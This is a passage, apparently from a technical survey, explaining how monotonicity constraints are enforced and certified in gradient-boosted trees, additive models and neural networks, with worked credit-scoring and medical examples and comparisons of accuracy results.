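In an older release of the Python library scikit-learn, the source file *grower.py* prevents this by passing bounds down the tree. After a split on an input that should raise the output, the software takes the midpoint of the two values, here 0.4. No later value in the left branch may be higher than the midpoint, and none in the right branch may be lower. The 0.5 and the 0.3 therefore both become 0.4, so a second late payment leaves this applicant's risk unchanged. For an input that should lower the output, the midpoint is instead the minimum for the left branch and the maximum for the right. A split on an unconstrained input passes the existing bounds to both branches.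 A test file in the library, *test monotonic contraints*, checks that the two values below a left-hand node are in the right order and do not exceed the midpoint.

The midpoint rule is stricter than monotonicity requires. If both branches had split by income, with values of 0.5 and 0.1 on the left and 0.9 and 0.3 on the right, a second late payment would raise the risk at either income level. The rule would still change both the 0.5 and the 0.3 to 0.4.

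*A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) gives an example in which the midpoint cap causes a large error. The first split produces values of 0.3 and 0.6, so the left branch is capped at 0.45, although one group there has a true value of 0.7. The paper proposes two looser rules. The faster one caps the left branch at the lowest value currently on the right, which is 0.5 after the right branch splits into 0.5 and 0.8. The slower one compares only regions that a change in the constrained input could connect. It compares the group with a true value of 0.7 to the region with value 0.8, so the group can keep its correct value.

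In predicting from census data who earned more than $50,000 a year, their best method reduced the loss by up to 1% early in training and by about 0.1% at its best point. LightGBM, the library they modified, now offers both looser rules. Its default is still the midpoint method, which its documentation describes as over-constraining the predictions.

Auguste and colleagues also found that splitting on a constrained input near the top of a tree can be a poor choice, because the resulting bounds affect almost every later split. The software doesn't account for this effect when it chooses the split. They therefore reduce the calculated benefit of constrained splits by an amount that shrinks with depth. With the penalty set to 1, a constrained split keeps none of its benefit at the top of the tree, half one level down and three quarters at the level below. XGBoost's documentation notes a related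 problem. When the software considers only a few candidate splits, the constraint may rule out all of them and leave the tree unnecessarily shallow.

The guarantee also depends on the settings. LightGBM can fit a small linear model inside each leaf instead of a single value. It then enforces the constraint when choosing splits but not when fitting the linear models, so predicted risk could still fall as late payments increase within a leaf. It also cannot constrain a categorical input, such as the purpose of a loan, because the categories have no natural order.

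### One curve for each input

A monotone boosted model may contain hundreds of trees, and a reader who knows the direction of every constrained effect still can't see the effects themselves. A generalised additive model makes them visible by giving each input its own function:

f(x) = α + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ).

A reader can plot each function as a curve that shows its input's entire effect, because nothing else in the model uses that input. The calibrators in lattice models are similar curves, but their outputs then interact inside the lattice. In a neural additive model, each function is a small neural network, which the reader can understand from its curve alone.

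For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, the sum is usually the logarithm of the odds. If the curve for late payments rises by 0.7 between zero and one, the first late payment roughly doubles the odds of default for every applicant, but the change in probability depends on the other inputs, such as income. Doubling the odds raises a 2% risk to about 4%, and a 40% risk to about 57%.

Monotonicity is easy to check in an additive model, because the model is monotone in an input exactly when that input's curve never moves against the required direction. But no input can change the effect of another, so the model cannot make savings matter more for people with irregular incomes, for instance.

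### Comparing one late payment with another

Individual monotonicity, Chen and Ye's name for the property defined at the start, concerns one input at a time. A lender may also want one input to matter more than another. Let u and v be two counts, with u the more serious, and let c be any positive amount. Weak pairwise monotonicity requires

f(u, v + c) ≤ f(u + c, v) whenever u = v,

with all other inputs fixed. Strong pairwise monotonicity requires the same inequality for every u and v. In both cases, Chen and Ye also require individual monotonicity in both inputs.

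Their example of the weak form compares late payments from the last two years with older ones. For an applicant with one of each, another recent late payment must raise the risk at least as much as another old one. For an applicant with five recent late payments and no old ones, the weak form imposes no such requirement, because a sixth recent one may reasonably add less risk than a first old one. The strong form suits comparisons between delays of 60 days or more and delays of 30 to 59 days, because the longer delay is worse however many of either kind the applicant already has.

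Additive models can easily satisfy the weak form, which only requires the curve for u to be at least as steep as the curve for v at each value. The strong form requires the flattest part of u's curve to be at least as steep as the steepest part of v's. If the effect of long delays levels off, as it usually does, the strong form prevents short delays from having any effect.

Chen and Ye give a numerical example in which ordinary testing would miss the problem:

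| Delays of 60+ days | Delays of 30–59 days | True risk | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the data contain no borrower with one long and one short delay, the additive model fits every record perfectly. But it predicts a higher risk for that combination (0.5) than for two long delays (0.4), so a borrower with one of each could lower their predicted risk by letting the short delay become a long one. If borrowers learn to do this, the combination will stay rare in future data.

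Chen and Ye give such inputs a joint function and keep separate curves for the rest. They enforce all three kinds of monotonicity with penalties computed on an evenly spaced grid, and they raise the penalties and retrain until no violation remains on the grid. This method doesn't guarantee monotonicity by construction, and they acknowledge that they have no certificate for it between grid points.

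The method was tested on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset with separate counts of payments that were 30–59, 60–89 and 90 or more days late. Removing incomplete records left 120,969 borrowers, a quarter of whom were used for testing. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, which is 50% for random guessing.

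| Model | AUC | Classification error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 79.5% | 6.6% |
| Additive, unconstrained | 79.8% | 6.6% |
| Additive, individual and weak pairwise constraints | 80.0% | 6.6% |
| Joint function for delays, strong pairwise constraints | 80.2% | 6.5% |

The classification errors are not very informative, because a model that predicted no defaults would be wrong for only about 6.9% of these borrowers. The differences in AUC are also small. With about 2,100 defaulters in the test set, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, though the models share part of that error. The effect of the constraint is easiest to judge by comparing the two additive models, at 79.8% and 80.0%, since the last model also has a more flexible form. The results suggest that the constraints do little harm to predictive performance here, but don't establish an improvement.

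The models differ more in how they treat individual borrowers. In the unconstrained additive model, 30–59 day delays became more important than 60–89 day delays once a borrower had more than one. The weakly constrained model corrected this but still failed the strong condition. For example, a borrower with one delay of 90 days or more and two of 60–89 days gets a total for delays of 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4. A borrower with one delay of each length has a milder record but gets 1.7 + 1.4 + 0.8 = 3.9. The joint function gives them 3.2 and 3.1, which is the right order.

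The joint function's values also show how weak a monotonicity constraint can be. For borrowers with no delay of 90 days or more, one delay counts for 1.7 whether it lasted 30–59 or 60–89 days, and two delays of the same kind count for 2.3. The definition allows ties, so a model can satisfy the strong condition while treating the longer delay as no worse than the shorter one, at least to one decimal place.

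### Accuracy with and without the constraint

Koklev measured more systematically how much predictive performance is lost by requiring individual monotonicity, using boosted trees from three libraries (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) on five public credit datasets. For each of the fifteen combinations of library and dataset, he trained a constrained and an unconstrained model on the same data and searched the same grid of settings for both. He then resampled the test set 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty of the difference in performance.

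Koklev reports the loss in performance as a percentage of the unconstrained model's score. For example, he reports a fall in AUC from 80% to 79.2% as 1%, rather than 0.8 percentage points. He also uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 otherwise). This score matters when a bank uses the probabilities to set prices or capital. The table gives averages over the three libraries, and a positive figure means that the constrained model did worse.

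| Dataset | Training records | Constrained inputs | AUC cost | Brier cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

On the two largest datasets, the constraint barely reduced performance. Lending Club is the most realistic test, because Koklev trained on loans issued up to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018, as a lender would. German Credit has only 300 test records, and the uncertainty intervals for the three libraries together range from a gain of 1.9% to a loss of 3.2%, so it provides little evidence of the constraint's effect.

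The monotonicity constraint reduced performance most on Polish Bankruptcy, a dataset of companies' financial ratios. AUC fell by 2.0% to 2.9%, depending on the library, but AUC alone understates the loss. A measure that focuses on how well a model identifies the rare positive cases, here the 4.7% of companies that went bankrupt, fell by 13.6% to 16.4%.

Koklev suggests that constraining 41 inputs with so few records left the model too little flexibility. Five datasets aren't enough to test that explanation, because size, number of inputs and type of borrower all vary together. Alternatively, many of the ratios may not have a monotone effect. For example, the ratio of profit to equity is positive both for a healthy company and for one with losses and negative equity. Part of the drop in performance could also come from the software, since LightGBM's default midpoint rule restricts trees more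 than monotonicity requires.

The uncertainty intervals are probably too narrow as well. Koklev split each dataset into training and test data only once and resampled only the test records, so the intervals don't reflect how much the results would vary with different training data.

### When the constraint is wrong

A constraint can do much more damage if the true effect isn't monotone. Suppose a lender has three equally large groups of applicants. The true default rate is 30% for those with few open credit accounts, 10% for those with a moderate number and 30% for those with many. The lender wrongly requires predicted risk never to fall as the number of accounts rises.

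The best increasing fit, with equal weights, is the set of predictions p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ that minimises

(p₁ − 30)² + (p₂ − 10)² + (p₃ − 30)².

The first two true rates are in the wrong order, so the model minimises squared error by giving both groups the same prediction. Because the groups are equal in size, that prediction is the average of their true rates, 20%. The model can still predict the third group's true rate.

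| Number of accounts | True default rate | Best increasing fit |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 30% | 20% |
| Moderate | 10% | 20% |
| Many | 30% | 30% |

The model now predicts twice the true risk for the safest applicants, and its prediction for the first group is a third too low. A lender that accepts applicants with a predicted risk of up to 15% would reject everyone, including the group with a true default rate of 10%. With a limit of 25%, it would accept the first group, which it should reject. Comparing the average prediction with the overall default rate would not reveal these errors, because both are still 23.3%. AUC would fall from about 62% to 56%.

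Koklev tested a cruder mistake by reversing every constraint, so that, for instance, a higher income had to increase the predicted risk. With XGBoost, the average drop in AUC grew from 0.9% to 8.6%, and the drop on Give Me Some Credit grew from 0.2% to 21.2%. On Polish Bankruptcy, the drop was only 1.6 times as large with the constraints reversed. If the original directions had been mostly right and important, reversing them should have lowered AUC far more, which supports the suspicion that many of those ratios have no single direction.

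A complete reversal is also easier to notice than a U-shaped effect, because it contradicts what loan officers expect. Koklev left age unconstrained where its effect was ambiguous, since default risk often falls and then rises again with age. XGBoost's documentation shows what a monotonicity constraint does to a non-monotone effect, using simulated data with a rising trend and a wave added to it. The unconstrained model reproduced both, while the constrained model kept only the trend. The wave was part of the true relationship, but its absence can't be detected from the constrained curve alone.

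### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example of a surprising curve comes from medicine. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained additive models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The models gave patients with asthma a lower risk than otherwise similar patients without it, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. This happened because hospitals had treated the patients with asthma more aggressively, often in intensive care, which reduced their death rate.

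The model described the records correctly, but the records were unsuitable for the hospital's purpose. The hospital wanted to know who could safely stay at home, and patients with asthma had a low death rate because they had not stayed at home. Asthma had its own visible term in the model, so the team could see the problem and correct that term.

A monotonicity constraint could have hidden the asthma problem. Asthma is a yes-or-no input, so requiring that it never lower the predicted risk would have produced the same pooling as in the lending example, with patients who differed only in whether they had asthma getting the same prediction. A reader would see a flat effect, which is less alarming than a protective one but also false. The underlying fault would remain and could distort the effect of any other condition that had led doctors to give extra treatment.

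A constraint supplies knowledge that the data lack. The pneumonia records don't show how patients with asthma would fare without intensive care, but doctors have a good idea whether they would do better or worse. In Chen and Ye's example of late payments, the combination that exposes the fault never appears in the data, so modellers could not notice the fault from a surprising curve.

Small datasets give another reason to use such knowledge. Chen and Ye trained models on the records of 299 patients with heart failure, and in the unconstrained additive model, diabetes and high blood pressure raised the predicted chance of survival. With constraints, the classification error fell from 18.9% to 17.6%. That is a difference of one patient in a test set of about 74, so the justification for the constraint has to come from medical knowledge.

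Lenders can use constraints and still get the warning if they also train an unconstrained model. Koklev recommends plotting how the unconstrained model's predictions change as one input varies, both for individual borrowers and on average, then comparing those curves with the constrained model's. Chen and Ye could report the odd result for diabetes only because they had trained both versions. In the pneumonia data, the same comparison would show predicted risk falling with asthma in the unconstrained model and staying flat in the constrained one, but someone would still have to ask the doctors why it falls.

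## Certified monotonic networks: a penalty followed by a proof

Monotone designs restrict a network's form before training. Liu and colleagues instead trained an ordinary ReLU network with a penalty on negative slopes, then tried to prove that no negative slope remained anywhere in the input range. If the proof failed, they raised the penalty and trained again. A network that passes has the same guarantee as a monotone design, but its weights can have either sign.

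### The penalty

The penalty is the average, over random points x in the input range, of

Σ max(0, −slope of f in input i at x)²,

where the sum runs over the inputs that should raise the output. A slope of 0.5 adds nothing, while a slope of −0.5 adds 0.25. Training minimises the usual prediction loss plus λ times this penalty. At every training step, the team draws 1,024 new points uniformly from the input range, so over thousands of steps the points cover the range far better than one batch could.

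This penalty has no effect once a slope reaches zero, and Liu and colleagues found that the smallest slope always ended up slightly below zero. They therefore added a small margin b. Their printed formula uses max(b, −slope)², which is probably a mistake, because it is constant for every slope above −b and so would not correct small negative slopes. A term such as max(0, b − slope)² would match their description, since it penalizes every slope below b.

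Even with a margin, random points can miss a violation. Suppose a lender's score falls as income rises only when each of five other inputs lies in one particular tenth of its range. Those conditions hold in one hundred-thousandth of the input space, so a batch of 1,024 random points has about a 1% chance of including a point where they hold. When it does, that point makes up a tiny part of the average.

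### A violation that plots can miss

A penalty alone isn't enough to guarantee monotonicity. Liu and colleagues trained the COMPAS network from the opening section with one, and the network still violated the constraint. Its four monotone inputs are counts of prior adult convictions, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours and other convictions. The violation, which the single-input plots missed, came from lowering at least two of these counts together.

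An invented network with two of these counts shows how this can happen.

| | No adult conviction | One adult conviction |
|---|---|---|
| No juvenile felony | 3 | 1 |
| One juvenile felony | 1 | 2 |

A person with one adult conviction and one juvenile felony has a score of 2. Removing either lowers the score to 1, so both plots for this person rise as they should. But someone with neither has a score of 3, so in the top row a first adult conviction lowers the score from 3 to 1. The plots miss this fault because neither includes the left-hand entry of that row.

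Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, note that a function is jointly monotone in several inputs if and only if changing any one of them alone never violates monotonicity, whatever the values of the other inputs. One-input plots would therefore be enough if an auditor could draw them for every possible person. Plots for one person, or for everyone in the records, leave the rest of the input range unchecked.

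Averaging over people doesn't solve the problem. *Black-box Methods for Restoring Monotonicity* (2020) points out that a function can fail to be monotone even if all its marginals (the average curves for single inputs) are monotone. If the top row of the table were 2 and 1 and the bottom row 2 and 4, the average score would rise from 2 to 2.5 with an adult conviction and from 1.5 to 3 with a juvenile felony. But a first adult conviction would lower the score of anyone without a juvenile felony from 2 to 1.

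To search for a violation involving a particular person, Liu and colleagues fix the nine other inputs, let the four counts take any values no higher than that person's own, and compute the highest score the network can produce. If it exceeds the person's score, they have found a violation. Otherwise, they have proved that no violation of this kind exists for that person.

### Finding the smallest slope

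A guarantee for everyone requires the smallest slope over the whole input range. For a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ),

each unit is either on, with a positive sum, or off. A unit that is on contributes its outgoing weight aᵢ times its weight on the chosen input to the slope. A unit that is off contributes nothing. The slope can therefore take only a limited number of values, one for each pattern of on and off units. The problem is to find the lowest value among the patterns that some input actually produces.

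A network with one input and two units is small enough to work through:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between −1 and 3.

Let z₁ be 1 when ReLU(x) is on and 0 when it is off, and define z₂ the same way for ReLU(x − 1). The slope is then 2z₁ − z₂.

| Values of x | z₁ | z₂ | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 to 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| none | 0 | 1 | −1 |

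The smallest slope of f is 0, so f is monotone. A check based only on the signs of the weights would reject it, because the path through ReLU(x − 1) has a weight of 1 × (−1) = −1. That negative path lowers the slope from 2 to 1 at x = 1, and the slope of a ReLU network with non-negative weights cannot decrease as x increases.

The proof has to exclude the last row of the table, and it does so with linear inequalities that tie each z to x. Over the input range, x lies between −1 and 3, and x − 1 lies between −2 and 2. The inequalities are

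- x ≤ 3z₁ and x ≥ −(1 − z₁)
- x − 1 ≤ 2z₂ and x − 1 ≥ −2(1 − z₂).

If z₁ = 0, the first line requires x to be at most 0, and if z₂ = 1, the second requires x to be at least 1. No x satisfies both, so z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1 cannot occur together. Minimising 2z₁ − z₂ under these conditions is a mixed-integer linear program, which means the objective and constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers.

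A network with 100 hidden units has about 10³⁰ on/off patterns, too many to try one by one. Solvers for these programs usually begin by allowing each z to be a fraction. In the example, the lowest slope is then −0.5, at x = 0 with z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0.5. This bound is too low to prove monotonicity, so the solver splits the problem on z₂. If z₂ = 0, the slope is 2z₁, which is at least 0. If z₂ = 1, then x is at least 1 and z₁ is at least ⅓, which gives a bound of −⅓. The solver then splits this second case on z₁, which rules out z₁ = 0 and leaves a slope of 1. The smallest slope overall is therefore 0.

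Allowing fractions can only lower the minimum, so the result is a lower bound on the true minimum. If any such bound over the full problem is zero or higher, the network is certified and the solver can stop. Stopping early matters for large networks because Liu and colleagues consider an exact solution impractical with around 1,000 whole-number variables. On COMPAS, certifying a network with 100 units in its first layer took less than four seconds on a 48-core machine.

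The training loop starts with λ = 1 and multiplies it by ten each time the proof fails. The smallest slope generally rose with λ in the two networks for which the team plotted both. But a certificate doesn't show that a network is useful, because a network that gives everyone the same score would pass. A very large penalty could therefore produce a certificate by flattening the effects the lender wanted to learn.

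### Two layers at a time

In a deeper network, a path contributes to the slope only if every unit along it is on. Writing this condition as a linear program requires a new yes-or-no variable for each combination of units. Three hidden layers of 20 units give 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations, and Liu and colleagues expected that solvers could not handle a network of this size in a reasonable time, such as an hour.

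*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* therefore splits a deep network into consecutive pairs of layers and certifies each pair separately. If every pair is monotone, the entire network is too. The method also applies the penalty to each pair during training, so that the separate proofs are likely to succeed.

This method can reject a network that is monotone as a whole. If one pair computes h = −x and the next computes −h, the result is x, which is monotone, even though neither pair is. The proof for a later pair also lets each input take any value within its range, independently of the others. Even if two hidden units always rise and fall together, the proof has to cover cases where one is high and the other low. A pair can therefore fail because of a combination that no possible applicant would produce.

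In every second layer, the method constrains only half the units and removes all connections from the monotone inputs to the other half. The unconstrained units can then respond in any direction to inputs that have no monotonicity requirement, and the guarantee still holds.

Certifying one layer at a time would take much less computation, but it would amount to checking the signs of the weights. Certifying layers in pairs allows positive paths to compensate for negative ones. Liu and colleagues counted paths in four of their certified networks and found that between 28% and 43% had a negative product of weights. In the largest, the count was 42,972 out of 100,000. Checking the signs of the weights would therefore not have shown that these networks are monotone.

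### Accuracy on four datasets

Liu and colleagues compared their certified networks with other monotone models on four datasets: COMPAS, Loan Defaulter, Blog Feedback and Chest X-Ray. In Blog Feedback, the model uses 276 inputs, 8 of them monotone, to predict how many comments a blog post will receive in the next 24 hours. In Chest X-Ray, it predicts disease from an image and four other inputs, and the predicted risk must not fall with age or with the number of follow-up examinations. The table gives root-mean-square error (lower is better) for Blog Feedback and test accuracy for the other three datasets.

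| Dataset | Certified network | Monotone XGBoost | Deep lattice network | Non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.5% | 67.9% | 67.3% |
| Loan Defaulter | 65.2% | 63.7% | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| Chest X-Ray | 66.3% | 64.4% | 65.4% | 64.7% |
| Blog Feedback | 0.158 | 0.176 | 0.161 | 0.168 |

The certified network did best on all four, although some of its leads are tiny. Its lead of 0.3 percentage points over XGBoost on COMPAS amounts to about four of the 1,235 people in the test set. Its 1.5-point lead over XGBoost on Loan Defaulter is more convincing because that test set has about 70,000 loans, but the deep lattice network came within 0.1 points of the certified network there.

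The column for non-negative weights is the most informative about the method, since those networks had the same structure as the certified ones. The certified networks, which allow negative weights, did better on COMPAS, Chest X-Ray and Blog Feedback, and almost the same on Loan Defaulter. They also had fewer parameters than the deep lattice networks, with 8,492 on Blog Feedback compared with 27,903.

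The chest X-ray result has a different explanation. Liu and colleagues used an existing image network to turn each X-ray into a set of features, and their method could continue training that network along with the rest of the model. XGBoost and the deep lattice network had to work with fixed features. When the team also fixed the features for its own method, accuracy fell from 66.3% to 62.3%, below every other method tested on this dataset. Being able to train the whole system is an advantage of using a penalty, but the comparison doesn't show that the certified network makes better use of the same features.

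None of these comparisons measures how much the monotonicity constraint reduces accuracy, because every model in them is monotone. The appendix compares networks of different sizes but doesn't include one trained without the constraint. The team compared constrained and unconstrained networks only in a separate experiment with handwritten digits, where their accuracy on ordinary test images was almost the same.

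### Where to apply the penalty

With many inputs, uniformly random points rarely resemble real cases. If real cases occupied only half the range of each of 276 inputs, a random point would have a 1 in 2²⁷⁶ chance of landing among them. The penalty could be close to zero on the random points while the slope was negative for many real blog posts.

Liu and colleagues recognised that sampling could fail on Blog Feedback, so they added a linear layer that compresses the 268 inputs without a monotonicity requirement into 10 numbers, and trained it with the rest of the network. The penalty then had to cover 18 dimensions instead of 276. Under the same assumption about half-ranges, about one random point in 262,000 would fall among real records, so most batches of 1,024 points would still contain none.

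Applying the penalty only at training records has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out unusual applicants. *Monotonicity Regularization* (2022) argues that the choice of points determines where a network becomes monotone, and that earlier penalties had produced networks monotone only in a small part of the input space. It proposes applying the penalty at mixtures of training examples and random points. For example, a point halfway between a real loan application and a random one is in a region that neither random points nor training records cover well.

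In Liu and colleagues' method, poor sampling mainly makes training harder, because the proof step detects any violations the penalty missed. The choice of points matters much more without a proof. *DIM* (2025), a penalty method for deep networks, has no proof step. It uses held-out data to select λ from six values from 0 to 1, aiming for low prediction error without much loss of compliance. Compliance is the share of neighbouring predictions that follow the expected trend, so a network can score perfectly and still have violations between the tested points.

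*DIM* includes λ = 0, which gives it an unconstrained baseline. On artificial data with a strictly monotone pattern, the penalty reduced error by up to 19.6% for one network and left it nearly unchanged for simpler ones. Because such data favour the constraint, this is evidence that a correct constraint can help, but not that the penalty is harmless in general. *DIM* warns that too strong a penalty makes predictions worse.

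### Training on counterexamples

Sivaraman and colleagues used a solver to search for violations instead of relying on random points. For each training example, their tool, COMET, searches for two points that match the example on every input not constrained to be monotone. One has the highest possible output among points that are no higher than the example on any monotone input. The other has the lowest possible output among points that are no lower than the example on any monotone input. If either point violates monotonicity, COMET adds it to the training data and retrains the network.

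The true labels of the added points are unknown, so COMET has to assign them. For classification, it gives each point the label of the training example that led to it. For regression, it averages the network's predictions for the example and its counterexamples and uses the average as the label for all of them. Suppose a network predicts a price of 300,000 for a three-room house, 320,000 for the same house with two rooms and 280,000 with four. All three versions get a label of 300,000 for the next round. This pulls the predictions together and removes the downward trend, but it also replaces the real price of the three-room house with an average of the network's predictions.

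Retraining reduced the number of test examples with violations by 62% on average. Results ranged from removing all 84 violations in one case to lowering the average from 60 to 40 in another. Because some violations usually remained, Sivaraman and colleagues added a correction at prediction time that guarantees monotonicity.

The correction replaces the network's output with a monotone envelope. The upper envelope at a point is the highest output among points that are no higher on the monotone inputs and the same on the others. The lower envelope is the lowest output among points that are no lower on the monotone inputs and, again, the same on the others. In the invented table of convictions, the upper envelope gives everyone a score of 3. The lower envelope gives a score of 2 to the person with one of each and 1 to everyone else. Both are monotone but give people very different scores, and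 COMET keeps the one that fits the training data better.

The search has to change all the monotone inputs together. If it changed one at a time, the person with both an adult conviction and a juvenile felony would keep a score of 2, because removing either one alone gives a score of only 1. Someone with only an adult conviction would get 3, the score of the person with neither. Adding a juvenile felony would then lower the score from 3 to 2, so the corrected scores would still violate monotonicity.

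Sivaraman and colleagues also trained unconstrained networks, so their results do measure how much the monotonicity constraints reduce accuracy. The table gives mean squared error for Auto MPG and Boston Housing (house prices), and accuracy for Heart Disease. The constrained inputs are weight and engine displacement for Auto MPG, crime rate for Boston Housing, and blood pressure and cholesterol for Heart Disease.

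| Dataset | Unconstrained | Envelope only | Retraining and envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | 9.33 | 9.63 | 8.89 |
| Boston Housing | 14.37 | 14.02 | 11.07 |
| Heart Disease | 85% | 85% | 86% |

The envelope alone changed accuracy very little, even though the original networks violated monotonicity for more than half the test cars in Auto MPG and almost all the test patients in the heart-disease data. Many of these violations must have been small or had little effect on whether the predictions were correct.

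Average error was lower after retraining, especially on Boston Housing, but the evidence for an improvement is weaker than it looks from the averages. The results come from only three data splits, and the reported uncertainties for Boston Housing are 2.4 for the unconstrained network and 3.0 for the retrained one. The retrained networks also had up to 40 more rounds of training, and the experiment had no control with the same extra training but no counterexamples. When the team selected the version with the fewest violations instead of the best training fit, the envelope's error on Auto MPG and Boston Housing was higher than without retraining.

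In the earlier benchmark table, several designs that are monotone by construction had errors between 7 and 8 on Auto MPG, lower than all three of these results. Different teams tuned the models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, but it is some evidence that guaranteeing monotonicity by construction doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

The envelope also slows prediction, because every prediction requires a call to the solver. On Auto MPG this took a few seconds, and the time grew with the size of the network. The envelope also makes predictions harder to interpret. The score for one applicant may be the network's output for a different, hypothetical applicant, so a loan officer who examined only the original network's calculation would not find the score the lender used.

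### Other certificates

Proving monotonicity for every input at once is much slower than correcting one prediction. Sivaraman and colleagues report that finding the worst violating pair for a single input of the Auto MPG network, which had only three layers of 12 units, took 48 minutes. Their search avoids calculating slopes by comparing the network's outputs at two points. A deep network then needs two on/off variables per unit, or 120 for three layers of 20, instead of one for each of the 8,000 combinations of units. The pairwise decomposition of Liu and colleagues avoids searching the whole network this way, but it rejects some valid networks.

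Progress on general verification tools may help. Wurm shows that checking monotonicity has the same worst-case complexity as checking that a network's outputs stay within given limits whenever its inputs do. Existing tools for checking output limits, which developers compare in an annual competition, can therefore decide monotonicity without modification. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) proves, by a reduction from logical formulas, that the problem remains hard in the worst case even for networks restricted to yes-or-no inputs.

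Smooth activation functions need another approach because their slopes can take infinitely many values. Liu and colleagues describe an extension that divides the range of each unit's summed input into intervals and replaces the activation function's slope with its lowest or highest value in each interval. This gives a lower bound on the network's slope. Narrower intervals tighten the bound but add whole-number variables.

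*A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* uses the safe neighbourhoods described in the opening section. Its algorithm, LipVor, divides the input range into cells, each containing the points closer to one tested point than to any other. LipVor certifies the network if the safe neighbourhood around every tested point covers its cell. Otherwise, it tests the far corner of an uncovered cell, recalculates the cells and repeats the check. If it finds a point where the slope is below a chosen positive threshold ε, it adds that point to the penalty for another round of training.

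LipVor has a known maximum number of points to test, but it grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose each input runs from 0 to 1, ε is 0.1, and the slope changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. The maximum is then 11 points with one input, about 150 with two and more than four trillion with ten. A network with steep slopes may need far fewer, because its safe neighbourhoods are larger. But LipVor estimates how fast the slope can change by multiplying the sizes of the weights in successive layers. In a deep network, this can greatly overstate the true rate and make the neighbourhoods smaller than necessary.

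LipVor also cannot certify a network with flat regions, since a slope of zero gives a neighbourhood of radius zero. A credit score that stops rising above a certain income would fail certification, although it is monotonic by the usual definition.

A test that needs less computation exists for networks with polynomial activation functions. *BernBRS* (2026) writes each polynomial on an interval as a weighted average of a list of coefficients, with the weight shifting from the start of the list to the end as the input crosses the interval. If the coefficients never decrease along the list, the activation function never decreases on that interval. The test only compares neighbouring coefficients, but it can reject a monotone function. For example, the cubic with coefficients 0, 1, 0.5 and 1.5 rises throughout the interval but fails because 0.5 is less than 1. The test also covers only one unit's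 activation function, so the network's output can still fall as an input rises if the weights between units have the wrong signs.

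## Monotone links from hidden units to outputs

A designer can decide before training which way inputs such as income, late payments and prior convictions should move the output, because their meanings are already known. But the effect of a pixel depends on the pixels around it, so darkening one may help turn a 3 into an 8 or make no difference. In image networks, researchers therefore apply monotonicity between a layer of hidden units and the output.

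*MonoNet* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2019) leaves the layers from the input up to a chosen hidden layer, called the interpretable layer, unconstrained and makes every layer from there to the output monotone. The interpretable layer can compute any features of the input, but increasing the value of one of its units can move a given output in only one direction.

### The comparison with linear classifiers

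The argument for MonoNet starts from linear classifiers, which people find easy to read because the sign of a coefficient shows whether the output rises or falls when an input rises, whatever the values of the other inputs. In an ordinary nonlinear network, a hidden unit can count towards an answer for one image and against it for another, so a reader has to know the other units' values to tell which it does. A monotone link can be nonlinear, but its direction is the same for every image.

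Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez compare their design with self-explaining neural networks, an earlier method that scores the importance of each learned feature separately for each example. In MonoNet, the direction of each learned feature's effect on an output is the same for all examples, but the model doesn't provide importance scores.

An ordinary classifier already has one monotone layer. It computes its class scores as weighted sums of the units in the last hidden layer, so each unit affects a given score in a fixed direction and with a known weight. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez use this to argue that MonoNet can approximate anything an ordinary network can. They add that the design is meant for problems in which the output depends on the features monotonically but not linearly. Several monotone layers can do more with a few units than a single weighted sum can, so the layer that people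 have to read could be much smaller; in the first experiments it had three units.

### How MonoNet sets the directions

The monotone layers use non-negative weights, obtained by taking e^w for an unrestricted number w, as Sill did. On their own, these weights would let every unit raise every score but never lower one. MonoNet therefore multiplies hidden unit i by a learned number αᵢ before the monotone layers, and multiplies class score j by a learned number βⱼ after them. The slope of score j in unit i is then

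αᵢ × βⱼ × (a slope that is never negative).

The sign of αᵢβⱼ gives the direction of the effect. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez describe the directions as arbitrary for each pair of unit and class, but the product rules out many combinations of directions. A hypothetical network with two units and three classes shows why.

| | Cat (β = 1) | Dog (β = −1) | Horse (β = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A (α = 1) | raises | lowers | lowers |
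| Unit B (α = −1) | lowers | raises | raises |

Dog and horse have the same sign of β, so a unit that raises one score either raises the other or leaves it unchanged. With three classes, at least two always share a sign. MonoNet therefore cannot give each of the three animals a unit that raises that animal's score and lowers the other two, which is probably the clearest arrangement for a reader.

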